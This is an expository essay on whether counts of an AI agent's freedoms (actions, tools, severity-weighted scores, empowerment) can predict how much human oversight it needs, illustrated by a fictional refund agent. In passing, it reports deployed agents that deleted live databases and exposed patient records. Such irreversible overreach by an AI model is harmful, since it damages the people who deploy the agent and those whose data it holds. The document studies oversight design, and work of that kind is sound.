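# Degrees of freedom as a measure of how much oversight a system needs

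## What a degree of freedom is and what oversight costs

In mechanics, a degree of freedom is one independent way an object can move. A door has one, because it can only swing on its hinge. A drone in open air has six. Engineers count degrees of freedom to learn how many numbers describe a machine's position. Some writers have applied the idea to supervision, asking whether someone has to watch and correct a system more if it can vary in more ways. The question has become practical with AI agents, which are programs built on large language models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as web browsers, databases and payment systems. A company that deploys such agents has to decide how many people will watch them, preferably before anything goes wrong.

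Several fields have measures that might help estimate how much oversight a system needs. Some researchers count the actions open to an agent, others rate its autonomy on a scale, and W. Ross Ashby's law in cybernetics concerns how many responses a regulator needs. Most of these measures are based on the idea that a system with more freedom takes more work to supervise.

### Counting freedoms in a machine

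In *Configuration Space*, a chapter of their robotics textbook, Lynch and Park (2017) define a robot's configuration as a complete specification of the position of every point of the robot. The number of degrees of freedom is the smallest number of real-valued coordinates needed to represent the configuration. A door needs one coordinate, the angle about its hinge. A coin lying heads up on a table needs three: two for its position on the table and one for its orientation.

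A rigid body moving freely in space needs six, and the proof goes point by point. Choose a point A on the body. Placing it takes three coordinates. A second point B would take three more, but its distance from A cannot change, so B must lie on a sphere around A, and two numbers (a latitude and a longitude) are enough to place it. A third point C, off the line through A and B, has to keep its distance from both. That leaves it a circle, and one number. With A, B and C in place the whole body is in place, so the total is 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. Northwestern University's *Degrees of Freedom of a Rigid Body*, a teaching video, gives the general rule and extends it to any system, rigid or not:

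degrees of freedom = (sum of the freedoms of the parts) − (number of independent constraints)

A door lying loose in a workshop has six freedoms. Hanging it on a hinge adds five independent constraints, and one freedom is left.

The rule works only if the constraints are independent. Lynch and Park give the example of a flat linkage with three parallel bars. Its four moving links have three freedoms each, which makes 12, and its six hinge joints remove two each, which also makes 12. The rule therefore gives zero degrees of freedom, which would make the linkage rigid. Yet it moves, with one degree of freedom, because one of the parallel bars only repeats constraints that the rest of the linkage already provides. Counting the rules on a software agent can lead to the same error, since ten rules that forbid the same thing constrain the agent no more than one does.

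A correct count of degrees of freedom can still be the wrong one for a given purpose. The Delta robot, which has three jointed legs carrying a small platform, has 15 degrees of freedom by the formula, but only three of them move the platform. The other 12 are links twisting about their own long axes, so somebody checking where the robot puts things has only three coordinates to check. Similarly, if one joint in each of the six legs of a Stewart–Gough platform, the kind that carries many flight simulators, is replaced with a joint that has one more degree of freedom, the count rises from 6 to 12 but the platform moves as before.

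The mechanical count covers only quantities that vary continuously, so the coin on the table still has three degrees of freedom if it can lie heads or tails. Nearly everything a software agent chooses is discrete, such as which tool, file or customer. Taken literally, the mechanical definition would give such an agent no degrees of freedom. For AI, a degree of freedom therefore has to mean, more loosely, one independent way a system's state or behaviour can vary, and whoever uses the term has to decide which variations to count.

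### From movement to control

The philosopher Daniel Dennett connects degrees of freedom to control. In an interview, Tufts Now's *Our Brains, Our Selves* (2020), he says of the degrees of freedom in a robot's arm that "each one has to be controlled", and then calls a degree of freedom "an opportunity for control". Both remarks also apply to a drone, which can climb, drift, tilt and turn. Something has to manage each of these movements, since the wind will otherwise determine where the drone drifts, and each managed movement is also a means of steering. Dennett (2018), in *Facing up to the hard question of consciousness*, observes that clamping a degree of freedom simplifies the control problem, because it removes one item that would otherwise need a "pilot".

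Controlling each degree of freedom takes some of a controller's limited attention, so a system with more of them needs more attention. Using their number to measure the need for oversight assumes that the controller is the supervisor. Dennett's remark that each degree of freedom has to be controlled leaves open who controls it.

A quadcopter in the air, for example, has six degrees of freedom as a rigid body. In a doctoral thesis on quadcopter design, Alawadhi (2022) notes that the traditional kind gives control over only four of them: movement along three axes and rotation about the vertical one. Software on board turns the pilot's commands into propeller speeds. According to MathWorks' engineering tutorial *Setting Up the Control Problem*, such programmed control systems keep drones stable in flight with very little human intervention. Switching a drone from manual flight to holding its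 position automatically doesn't change how many degrees of freedom it has, but it leaves the person on the ground with far less to do. *Autonomy, Freedom and Control*, an online essay that builds on Dennett, similarly distinguishes a remote-controlled drone, whose operator determines what it does, from an autonomous one, whose on-board circuitry at least partly determines what it does.

Dennett's larger argument also counts against treating degrees of freedom as a measure of the work left to an outside overseer. He writes that every animal controls its own degrees of freedom acceptably under normal circumstances, or it would be extinct. Human beings have millions of them, and he thinks there isn't even a supervisor inside the head. He compares the self to the "virtual governor" of a power network, an effect of many linked generators that together hold a steadier frequency than any one could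 alone. If he is right, a system with many degrees of freedom has a large control problem, but it may already have solved that problem itself.

Defining a degree of freedom as an opportunity for control also causes a problem, because a system can move in ways that nobody controls. The pilot of Dennett's hot-air balloon can readily control only its vertical movement. The balloon also drifts sideways, so the pilot can reach a chosen field only by knowing how the wind blows near the ground. Having too few controls makes the job hard. Alawadhi's design instead uses twelve inputs to add the two degrees of freedom that an ordinary quadcopter lacks, which gives a controller complete command of position and attitude. *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom* (Dennett, 2019) uses ballistic trajectories to distinguish causing something from controlling it. Gravity and the throw determine where a stone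 lands, and nobody can correct its path in flight, much as nobody can correct an email after it is sent.

A narrower version of the original idea is probably still true. Other things equal, clamping a freedom makes a system easier to supervise, provided the freedom could lead to harm and the system did not already manage it reliably. Counting freedoms does not distinguish these from harmless or well-managed ones.

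### An agent that issues refunds

In a fictional example, an online shop uses an AI agent to answer complaints. The agent can do only four things: look up the current order, refund any whole-dollar amount from $1 to $200, send one of 20 template emails, and hand the case to a person.

The system's state at a given moment is everything that affects what can happen next: the order, the price the customer paid, and any refund already made. Its action space is the set of actions it can take at a step, which the description above lists in full. A trajectory is the sequence of actions and results as it handles one complaint.

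Agency and autonomy are harder to separate, and many writers use the words interchangeably. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat them as two things a designer can set separately. Agency is the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, and the agent's tools limit it. Autonomy is how far the designers let the agent run without a user's involvement. An agent that can only call a calculator but runs all day in the background with nobody watching has low agency and high autonomy. One that has many tools but keeps stopping to ask its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. Raising the refund agent's limit from 200 dollars to 2,000 would increase its agency. Dropping a rule that a clerk must approve each refund would increase its autonomy without changing its action space.

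Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, count a new tool as increasing agency only if it expands what the system can accomplish in the task at hand. A second way of looking up the same order adds nothing, much like the looser joints in the simulator's legs. They also treat reversibility as a property of the action, so a payment that is hard to recover stays hard to recover whether or not a person approved it. They argue that autonomy and agency constrain each other in practice, since an agent running at high autonomy gets less human correction and must therefore have less power to do damage. This is a plausible rule for designers, but they illustrate it with a sketch of curves and assume no formal relationship, so it can't be used to calculate how much oversight a given agent needs.

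The literature is divided on whether autonomy itself could be that number. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, argue that levels of autonomy help determine where oversight is needed, with little for agents that follow predefined workflows and perhaps much more for those that act independently. But as Feng and colleagues define it, high autonomy means that somebody has already chosen to involve people less. It describes that arrangement, which may be perfectly sound, as the background calculator shows. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, reports that most evaluations also confuse autonomy with capability, because they rely on benchmarks that test how well an agent performs and not how much involvement it requires from its user.

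### Oversight needed and oversight supplied

"Oversight" is also used loosely. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the supervision of a system by at least one person, who typically has the authority to influence what the system does or the results. In this account, the main objective of oversight is to reduce risk. A person can do that only if they have the power to change something, know enough about the situation, control their own actions, and intend to do the job.

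In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) argue for a sharper distinction between oversight and control. Control is operational and works in advance or in real time to prevent failures. Oversight either happens afterwards or is part of management and governance, and it aims to detect failures, repair them, and create incentives against future ones. The refund agent's 200-dollar ceiling is a control, while a weekly audit of its refunds is passive oversight. A clerk who follows the cases live and steps in when one goes wrong is doing active oversight, which triggers control. Manheim and Homewood concede that the distinction depends on where one draws the system's boundary. A factory line with a human inspector at its end can be seen as either an automated process under oversight or a single system that includes a person.

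Oversight is easier to measure if we define it broadly, as monitoring a system and intervening where needed to prevent or repair harm. The ceiling on refunds then counts as part of the agent's design, and we measure only the monitoring and intervention, human or automated, that the agent still needs with the ceiling in place.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes oversight demand, which is how much oversight a process needs, from oversight achieved, or supplied, which is how much it gets. The difference between the two is the oversight gap. The paper is about AI systems that do AI research, but its terms apply generally. Oversight capacity is the ability to provide oversight, including expertise, staff and monitoring tools. An organisation may have ample capacity and leave it unused, out of negligence or to save money.

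Chan and colleagues track changes in demand and leave its absolute level open, because different actors would accept different costs for the same safety. Fixing a tolerated level of harm removes that difficulty. Suppose that a supervisor who puts in an amount s of oversight leaves an expected harm of H(s). If the tolerated harm is L, the oversight demand is

D(L) = min { s : H(s) ≤ L }

the smallest amount of oversight that keeps expected harm at or below L. Written this way, demand is plainly not a property of the agent alone. It rises as the tolerated harm falls. It also depends on the supervisor, since an experienced clerk with good tools catches more wrong refunds in an hour than a novice does. And the minimum may not exist. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a car's fuel-injection system, which runs too fast for any person to oversee it in real time, so that adding more watchers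 would achieve nothing.

A system can get less oversight than it needs without anyone noticing. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users who must keep approving an agent's requests stop paying attention to what they approve. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses "oversight saturation" to mean that agents produce more than people can review, and warns that this may happen long before any visible failure. People also have a reason to provide too little oversight, because, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out, effective oversight can undermine the main reason for deploying agents, which is that they work by themselves. A log showing that a clerk approved every refund is therefore poor evidence of how much oversight the refunds needed.

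### Measuring demand and testing a predictor

Four quantities could stand in for oversight demand, and each of them misleads if the level of safety is free to move.

Reviewer time is the most direct measure. Chan and colleagues propose software that records how researchers divide their hours, including time spent reviewing AI output, but they caution that it would miss mental effort. They rightly class reviewer time as a measure of oversight achieved, because if the shop halves its reviewing budget, reviewer time halves but the agent is no easier to oversee. Reviewer time measures how much oversight the agent needs only when it is the time required to hold errors at a stated level, for example the minutes per hundred complaints that keep wrong refunds below one in a thousand.

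Interventions per task, the number of times a person stops or corrects the agent, are easy to log. They fall when the agent improves, but also when the reviewer gets tired, so the count needs a separate check for errors the reviewer let through.

Those missed errors can also be a measure. Chan and colleagues suggest recording what kind of human review each piece of AI output received, which defects came to light, and when. More defects would point to a wider oversight gap, but they would point to greater demand for oversight only if the level of oversight stayed constant, which few workplaces will achieve without deliberate effort.

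The last quantity is the number of machines that one person can supervise at an acceptable level of performance, which robotics researchers call fan-out. It suits the situation in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026), where a supervisor may be able to supervise one agent in detail but cannot do so for hundreds, and has to choose which of them to look at. Fan-out depends on what level of performance counts as acceptable, and a lower standard raises it.

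Once we have an outcome, we can ask whether degrees of freedom, or any other number, predict it. A fair test has four requirements. The first is that someone can compute the number before deployment, from the agent's design or from trial runs, because a manager has to assign reviewers before there is a live record.

The outcome must be measured separately. If an autonomy rating depends on how often an agent stops for approval, it will correlate with the number of approvals by construction.

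The comparison must also cover different agents. When a single agent gains tools over a year, it usually also gets a newer model and more experienced users, so nobody can tell which change altered the reviewing load. Evidence this broad is scarce. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers who work with agents, finds that most discussion of AI oversight is either conceptual or based on controlled studies that use largely artificial checking tasks and proxy measures.

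Finally, the number has to predict the reviewing load better than a simple baseline does. Chan and colleagues name three things that could raise oversight demand: systems that make more errors, systems that produce more output for review, and decisions with higher stakes. None of these is a count of what a system could do. Their closest proposed metric is a list of the actions that AI systems may take at each level of human approval, and they say only that demand may be higher when systems can take significant actions without review. For the refund agent, a baseline might be the number of complaints it handles in a day multiplied by its error rate on a sample of old cases, which the shop could work out in an afternoon.

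## Counting the actions an agent can take

The simplest way to measure an agent's freedom is to count the actions it can take. Adding up the number of different inputs each of its tools accepts gives the size of the action space at one step. If every action is available at each of n steps, the number of possible sequences is that total raised to the power n.

For the shop's refund agent, the sum is short:

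1 lookup + 200 refund amounts + 20 template emails + 1 handover = 222 actions

Large counts are easier to compare in bits. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and log₂ 222 is about 7.8, so eight well-chosen questions are always enough to identify the agent's next action. Over three steps there are 222³ sequences, or about 10.9 million (23.4 bits). Over ten steps there are about 3 × 10²³. Ten steps is a realistic number, since *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) cites a survey in which 68 percent of those deploying agents typically allowed no more than ten steps before a person intervened.

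A number of that size matters to an engineer who hopes to test every sequence before launch, but much less to the clerk who reviews a finished case, because the clerk reads only the sequence that happened.

Suppose the shop now lets the agent write its own emails, each 100 tokens long. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model produces one at a time. With a reasonable vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰ possible emails, a 470-digit number equivalent to about 1,560 bits. Measured in bits, the agent's freedom at each step has grown 200-fold, but the clerk has only about 75 words to read. Nearly all the new possibilities are gibberish that the model would practically never send. A few of the rest are new ways to do harm that the clerk has to look out for, such as promising money the shop doesn't owe or revealing another customer's address. This makes the clerk's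 job somewhat harder, but the figure of 1,560 bits doesn't show by how much. The measure works better for comparing two agents that both write freely, since doubling the length of an email doubles both the bits and the reading.

One problem with a plain count is that it gives every action the same weight, however unlikely it is. Entropy, the average uncertainty about which of several possibilities occurs, corrects for this. If the agent looks up the order in half of its steps, sends one standard email in a quarter, refunds the full price in an eighth, and hands the case over in the remaining eighth, its entropy is 1.75 bits, compared with 7.8 for the raw count. The shop could estimate the entropy from trial runs. Gibberish emails would add almost nothing to it, but unfortunately the same is true of rare disasters. If one step in a thousand were an unjustified 200-dollar refund, the entropy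 would rise by about a hundredth of a bit.

### What the count depends on

The figure of 222 came from a decision to count refunds in whole dollars. Other decisions would have been just as defensible:

| How refunds enter the count | Actions per step | Bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As one tool, with all inputs ignored (emails likewise) | 4 | 2.0 |
| In three bands: small, medium, large | 25 | 4.6 |
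| In whole dollars | 222 | 7.8 |
| In cents, if the shop allowed them | 19,923 | 14.3 |

The clerk's work is the same in every row. The count also depends on what is treated as a step. If the agent issued refunds by clicking through the shop's website, a screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels would offer it about two million places to click, or 21 bits per click, and it would take several clicks to send the customer the same 40 dollars.

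Two people can correctly count the actions available to the same agent and get different totals, because they may define a single action differently. A company could rank its own agents by fixing a convention, such as counting each possible input to a tool as one action and rounding amounts of money to whole dollars. But the ranking could change under a different convention. An agent with many tools but few possible inputs could rank above another agent if the company counts tools, and below it if the company counts inputs.

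Counting only tools avoids the arithmetic, but one tool can allow many different actions. If the refund agent gets a tool that runs code, its tool count goes from four to five. If the agent's computer also holds the passwords for the payment service and the mail server, the new tool can do everything the other four do, without the 200-dollar ceiling built into the refund tool. Stein calls tools like this general-purpose and contrasts them with narrow-purpose tools, such as one that only transfers a particular cryptocurrency. A narrow-purpose tool has a clear use and a clear risk, while a tool that operates a web browser can download either malware or a file the user needs.

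The count also doesn't measure harm. Removing the 20 email templates would lower it as much as removing the 20 largest refunds, but only removing the refunds would limit what the shop can lose. A tool that deletes the customer database would add only one to the count, though that one tool is enough to cause serious harm. Stein mentions deployed agents that deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records, and attributes such incidents to tools that let agents take irreversible actions.

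### Counting only what the agent may do

An obvious fix is to count only the actions the system would allow. If the payment software rejects any refund larger than the price of the order, the agent has 40 possible refunds on a 40-dollar order instead of 200, and 62 actions in all. If the software also allows only one refund per case, the number of three-step sequences falls from 238,328 to 68,728. If the software allowed only refunds of the exact price, the agent would have 23 actions.

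The corrected count describes the agent better, but it varies with the size of the order, and a 180-dollar order brings it back up to 202 actions. Its accuracy also depends on how the refund limit is enforced. A payment system that rejects large refunds removes those actions, whereas an instruction to the agent not to make them only makes them less likely.

Chan and colleagues rate their permission lists among the most feasible metrics to start with. Such a list is easy to write for the refund agent, but a list for an agent that can run code would have to include everything the code could reach.

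Even when the list of actions is complete, its length is a poor guide to how much reviewing is needed. The clerk who checks a refund mostly has to decide whether the complaint was justified, and that takes as long when the agent had 23 actions available as when it had 222. The shop may decide to check fewer refunds after cutting the permitted amounts, but only because a mistake can then cost less.

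### Weighting tools by severity

If stakes are what matter, they can go into the formula. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, do this for agents at financial institutions. They sort an agent's tools into four classes and give each class a weight: 0.5 for tools that only read internal data, 1 for those that only read external data, 2.5 for those that make reversible changes, and 5 for those that make irreversible ones, such as trades and wire transfers. With n_s tools in class s and a weight of w_s for that class, the tool score is

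T = min(Σ w_s n_s, 20)

The cap of 20 keeps a long list of harmless tools from dominating. The tool score then enters an overall risk score,

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

where I, from 1 to 10, is the greatest harm that a wrong output could do, and A, from 1 to 5, is the agent's autonomy. R can reach 38. Agents that score 28.5 or more belong to Tier 1, those below 15.2 to Tier 3, and the rest to Tier 2. The tier determines how much checking an agent gets before it may run. A Tier 1 agent needs tests against malicious prompts and at least 500 sample trajectories of its reasoning, whereas a Tier 3 agent needs only 50 samples and a check of its outputs.

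Narayanan and Nagaraj give the example of an agent that indexes documents with 60 read-only tools. Its tool total is 30, which the cap reduces to 20. With an impact of 2 and an autonomy of 1, the agent scores 9.2, well inside Tier 3. Adding the uncapped tool total to I × A would have given 32.

The same formula can be applied to the refund agent. Its lookup tool has a weight of 0.5, and the handover, which is easy to undo, has a weight of 2.5. Refunds and emails weigh 5 each because they are hard to take back, so T is 13. If the shop rates the impact at 4 and the autonomy at 4 (routine actions go unreviewed and exceptions go to a person), R is 14.8, which puts the agent in Tier 3. Letting the agent write its own emails doesn't change the score, so the jump to 1,560 bits no longer occurs. But if the shop rates the impact at 5 instead of 4, R rises to 17.2 and the agent moves up a tier, so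 the result now depends mostly on a manager's judgement of the impact.

If a clerk has to approve every action, autonomy (A) falls to 1 and the refund agent's score drops from 14.8 to 7.6. That drop makes sense if the score measures the risk left after the clerk's review, but not if it measures the clerk's work, which increases.

The cap also has a drawback. Four irreversible tools are enough to reach it, so an agent with 40 ways of moving money gets the same tool score as an agent with four. A tool that runs code would presumably weigh 5, the same as a tool that can only make a wire transfer.

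Under Narayanan and Nagaraj's formula, tools can add at most 8 points, and an agent needs 15.2 to leave Tier 3, so an agent with nothing but tools stays in the bottom tier. This result is weaker than their claim to have proved that the breadth of an agent's tools alone can never lift its tier, because tools can still move an agent across a boundary if it already has points from impact and autonomy. One agent in their inventory, which reports on capital, scores 24 without its tools and 29 with them, which moves it from Tier 2 to Tier 1. Harmless tools can have the same effect. An agent with an impact of 10, an autonomy of 4 and a single tool for executing trades scores 26. Letting it read 13 internal dashboards as well raises its score to 28.6, which is Tier 1.

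Narayanan and Nagaraj tested the framework in a simulation with 17 invented agents. They made one agent fail its check and confirmed that the system blocked exactly the six agents that depended on it, directly or through others. They also injected artificial changes into the agents' simulated reasoning, and their drift monitor flagged all seven affected agents and none of the other ten. Neither test involved a reviewer, so it is still unknown whether a higher R goes with more errors or more hours of checking. They describe the cap of 20 as a choice made for the simulation, which a real institution would have to calibrate on its own data.

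### A precedent in software security

Security researchers have long weighted and added up the things a program exposes. Pratyusa Manadhata and Jeannette Wing's metric defines a program's attack surface as the resources an attacker can use to do damage. These resources are methods (the routines through which data enters or leaves the program), channels such as network connections, and stored data items. The metric weights each resource by the damage it could do divided by the effort an attacker needs to reach it, and keeps a separate total for each of the three kinds.

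*Network Attack Surface*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, reproduces figures for Courier, a mail server. Courier has 45 entry and exit points that run with full control of the machine (a damage weight of 5) and that anyone can reach without logging in (an effort weight of 1). Another 141 run with an ordinary user's privileges (damage 3) and require a login (effort 3). The second group has about three times as many points, but weighting each point by its ratio of damage to effort gives the first group a total of 225 and the second 141. A severity-weighted count of an agent's tools works on the same principle, though Narayanan and Nagaraj's weights don't account for the attacker's effort.

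To validate the metric, Manadhata and Wing surveyed expert users and statistically analyzed Microsoft's security bulletins. Both broadly supported their choice of what to count and how to weight it. No count of agents' actions has as much evidence behind it yet. But this evidence is about where attacks come in and how serious they are, not how many hours a security team needs to keep a program safe. An agent's supervisor also has to deal with mistakes that no attacker caused.

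Zhang and colleagues object to always adding attack surfaces together. Adding is reasonable if an attacker can break in through any one of 25 classroom computers, because more computers mean more ways in. But if the attacker must break into a web server, then a mail server, then an administrator's machine, adding makes a longer path look more dangerous, even though each extra machine is another obstacle. Zhang and colleagues therefore convert each program's attack surface into a probability that the program has an exploitable flaw, and combine the probabilities according to whether the attacker needs all the machines on a path or any one of them. They use these probabilities only to compare programs, because the true values of the constants in the formula are impossible to obtain.

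The same objection applies to agents. Suppose the shop splits its refund tool in two, with one tool to propose a refund and another that has to confirm it. The agent now has five tools and a higher score. If each of the two independently goes wrong once in a hundred times, a wrong refund gets through once in ten thousand. The score doesn't reflect that improvement because a sum can't represent one tool depending on another.

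A formal definition did not settle what to count either. A literature review, *attack surface definitions*, found six themes in how researchers use the term "attack surface", and the papers it covers range from those about an entire network to those about the effect of single functions in one system.

### Goldratt's count of points to touch

Eliyahu Goldratt, who founded a school of management thought called the Theory of Constraints, used "degrees of freedom" in a way that nearly reverses the meaning used so far. According to *inherent simplicity preview* (2008), his book *The Choice* treats a system's complexity as how much difficulty it involves. He measures that by the system's degrees of freedom, the smallest number of points somebody must touch to affect the whole system. A system with thousands of parts can have very few degrees of freedom, according to *Degrees of Freedom*, a short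 entry on the term.

The reason is that the parts depend on one another. If causes act independently, about 20 percent of them produce 80 percent of the effects, which is the Pareto principle. *Simplicity and Silver Bullets* summarises the claim that when parts depend heavily on one another, far less than 1 percent of the causes determine more than 99 percent of the outcomes. According to the documentation for Flying Logic, a diagramming program, a more complex system likewise needs more relationships among its parts and so has fewer degrees of freedom overall. This resembles the rule in mechanics that each independent constraint between parts removes one degree of freedom. Goldratt, however, uses the idea to count the places where a manager can act, while the action count covers the things an agent might do.

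By Goldratt's measure, the refund agent might have two degrees of freedom, because all its money leaves through the payment service and all its messages through the mail server. The number stays at two if the shop allows refunds in cents, adds message templates, or lets the agent write freely. The count is also useful to a supervisor, because a ceiling or a delay at the payment service affects every refund at once.

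This measure doesn't fully capture the supervisor's workload, though. Holding every payment for approval involves only one point but could keep a clerk busy all day. The ratio of 1 percent to 99 percent is also only a rule of thumb, and finding the few points that matter may be most of the work with an unfamiliar agent. An agent that can run code may have a way around its restrictions that nobody has thought of.

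### How agents' tools have changed

Stein's study, done at the UK AI Security Institute, is the largest attempt to measure what actions agents can take. It covers tools published for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside software. An MCP server is a program that gives an agent one or more tools, such as for reading a calendar or controlling a browser. Stein collected 177,436 tools from 19,388 public servers. He then used a language model to sort them into perception tools, which read data; reasoning tools, which analyse it; and action tools, which change something outside the agent.

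Between November 2024 and February 2026, the share of action tools rose from 27 to 65 percent. *How are AI Agents used?*, a summary for general readers from the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives the starting share as 24 percent. Among tools from registered companies, the share rose from 21 to 71 percent. Most of the rise came from tools that operate a browser or a whole computer.

These are shares of downloads. Of the tools that developers published, only 36 percent were action tools, and about half were perception tools. Download figures were available for 3,854 of the servers, and Stein counts each installation of a server as one use of every tool on it. A server with 15 action tools therefore adds 15 to the action total each time somebody installs it, even if the agent then calls only one of them, or none. Stein cautions that the figures may mostly reflect what developers are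 trying out. They are good evidence that developers increasingly install tools that can act, but weaker evidence that agents act more often, which would take records of use to show.

The total number of public tools also grew, from about 4,900 in January 2025 to 177,000 in February 2026, a 36-fold increase. This growth does not by itself give each agent more freedom, because an agent has only the tools that somebody connects to it. The refund agent, for example, still has four tools.

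The growth of general-purpose tools matters more for counting actions than the rise in action tools. Their share of downloads rose from 41 to 50 percent, and 94 percent of general-purpose server downloads were of servers that could act. The labels behind this trend are less reliable than those behind the rise in action tools. Human experts agreed with the language model's labels 72 percent of the time on whether a server was general-purpose, compared with 81 percent on whether a tool perceives, reasons or acts.

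General-purpose tools can also require more frequent review. Stein notes that Claude Code, a programming agent, lets users allow or block narrow tools by name, but asks them to review potentially risky uses of general-purpose ones, such as fetching data from a website. A user may thus decide on a narrow tool once, in advance, but have to review a general-purpose tool every time the agent uses it. The number of reviews then depends on how often the agent calls the tool, which a list of tools doesn't show. Stein expects such reviewing to become arduous if general-purpose tools keep spreading.

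Stein also expects lists of tools to become less informative as this happens, and suggests tracking "skills" as well, which are written workflows that combine tools for a particular kind of task. Even that depends on people being able to inspect the tools before the agent starts work. The share of newly created servers that showed signs of being written with an AI system's help rose from 6 percent in January 2025 to 62 percent in February 2026. Stein writes that the method will stop being useful if agents come to build their own tools as they need them. A shop that wanted to count its agent's actions before deployment would then have no complete list to start from.

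## Counting the distinct effects an agent can have

Many of the refund agent's 222 actions could have the same result. If the payment server rejects any refund above $50, the agent can still request $51 or $200, but no money moves either way. A measure that counts effects treats these two requests and all lookups as one, because none of them changes anything.

The best-known measure of this kind is empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in *Empowerment* (2005). They wanted a general score for how good a situation is for an animal or robot, based on the options it leaves open. They considered counting the available actions, but several actions can lead to the same result, and an action's result can vary from one occasion to the next.

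### From mutual information to empowerment

Empowerment is built on mutual information, which is how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose the refund agent either refunds $40 or does nothing, with equal probability, and a clerk sees only the customer's balance. If every refund goes through, the balance tells the clerk exactly what the agent chose, and the mutual information between choice and balance is 1 bit. If the payment server is down, the balance never changes and the mutual information is zero. If the server loses half of all refunds at random, an unchanged balance leaves the clerk unsure, and the figure is about 0.31 bits. In symbols,

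I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

where H(S) is the entropy of the resulting state S, and H(S | A) is the entropy that remains once the action A is known.

This quantity depends on how often the agent picks each action. An agent that never issues refunds would score zero even with a perfect server. Empowerment removes that dependence by taking the highest value that any way of choosing could produce:

E = max I(A; S), over all probability distributions p(a)

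A is a sequence of n actions, S is the state after the last of them, and p(a) is the probability of sequence a. For the server that loses half of all refunds, the maximum is 0.32 bits, reached when the agent attempts a refund 40 percent of the time. Communications engineers call such a maximum a channel capacity. Klyubin and his colleagues treat the world as a channel from an agent's actions to what its sensors later detect.

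The formula becomes much simpler in a deterministic world, as Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) show in an introduction also called *Empowerment*. If each action has exactly one result, knowing the action leaves no uncertainty about the state, so H(S | A) is zero and the mutual information is just H(S). Entropy is highest when all the possible states are equally likely, and it then equals the logarithm of their number. Therefore

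E = log₂ (number of distinct states the agent can reach)

When results are partly random, a standard procedure called the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm finds the maximum by adjusting the probabilities in small steps.

With the $50 limit in place, one step of the refund agent gives

50 accepted refunds + 20 emails + 1 handover + 1 "nothing changes" = 72 outcomes

or about 6.2 bits, compared with 7.8 for the raw count. The "nothing changes" outcome covers 151 actions: the lookup and the 150 refunds that the server rejects. If the agent picked all 222 actions equally often, its actions would carry only 2.9 bits, because two-thirds of them would do nothing.

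The gap widens with more steps. If the order of events doesn't matter and a refund of $10 followed by one of $20 counts the same as a single refund of $30, the 49,284 possible two-step sequences produce only 1,402 distinct outcomes (15.6 bits versus 10.5). The number of sequences is always an upper limit on the number of distinct outcomes. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) states this limit for a version of empowerment in which each action can respond to what has happened so far. Over T steps, this empowerment can't exceed T times the logarithm of the number of actions.

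### Deciding which states are different

Empowerment depends on which states someone chooses to list. Counting refunds in cents would raise the figure, as it did for the raw count. If the shop recorded only whether it had paid a refund, there would be 23 outcomes and 4.5 bits. If the state included a log of every request the agent made, each of the 222 actions would leave a different entry and the figure would return to 7.8 bits. Salge and colleagues describe the same effect in a robot that can sense every action it has taken.

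Klyubin and his colleagues ask whether turning a page with the left hand differs from turning it with the right, and answer that it depends on whether one looks only at the page. They therefore count only the differences that the agent's own sensors can detect. In one of their simulations, an agent moves around a grid containing a box it can push. The agent's empowerment is the same everywhere on the grid if it can't sense the box, but higher near the box if it can, even though sensing the box doesn't let it do anything new to the world.

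Defining states by what the agent can detect is reasonable for studying how animals evolve, but it works poorly for oversight. The refund agent might email one customer's address to another and never observe any consequence. A supervisor would want the states to include whatever matters to the shop, whether or not the agent can detect it.

An agent's empowerment also depends on the number of steps considered. Salge and colleagues reproduce a maze of 100 cells in which an agent can move in four directions or stay put. Five steps allow 3,125 action sequences, but the agent can reach only 11 to 46 cells, depending on where it starts, which gives an empowerment of 3.46 to 5.52 bits. It has fewer options in a dead end than at a junction. Over 100 steps, however, it could get from any cell to any other, so every position would score the same. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek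 Gods", since an agent that can do everything sees no difference between one situation and another.

Even with a sensible list of states, empowerment gives harmful and harmless outcomes the same weight, as the raw count does. The shop could count only the harmful outcomes, but the outcome alone often doesn't show whether it was harmful. On a $40 order, a $50 refund is certainly wrong, but a $40 refund is right only if the goods really arrived broken, so the clerk has to read the complaint to judge it.

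### Estimates for language-model agents

A website has too many states to list, so *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) estimates empowerment from records of what agents did. Its method, EELMA, turns each observation and action into a short list of numbers that represents its meaning, then trains neural networks to pick out the observation that really came later from others drawn at random from different runs. If knowing the agent's action makes this easier, the action carried information about the future, and the size of the improvement gives the estimate in bits.

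They estimate "effective" empowerment, the information that the agent's actions carry under its usual behaviour, rather than the maximum over all the ways it could behave. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a similar quantity "on-policy empowerment" and points out that it can only be a lower bound on true empowerment. If an agent could wire money abroad but never does, the estimate leaves out that ability, which is a serious omission if the aim is to plan for what might go wrong.

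Song and colleagues first tested the method on two text games, a grid with boxes and the Tower of Hanoi, which are small enough to calculate the true values directly. The estimates had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with those values, and they remained accurate when a language model reworded the descriptions of each state. Simple counting was very inaccurate on the reworded descriptions because it treated every new wording as a new state.

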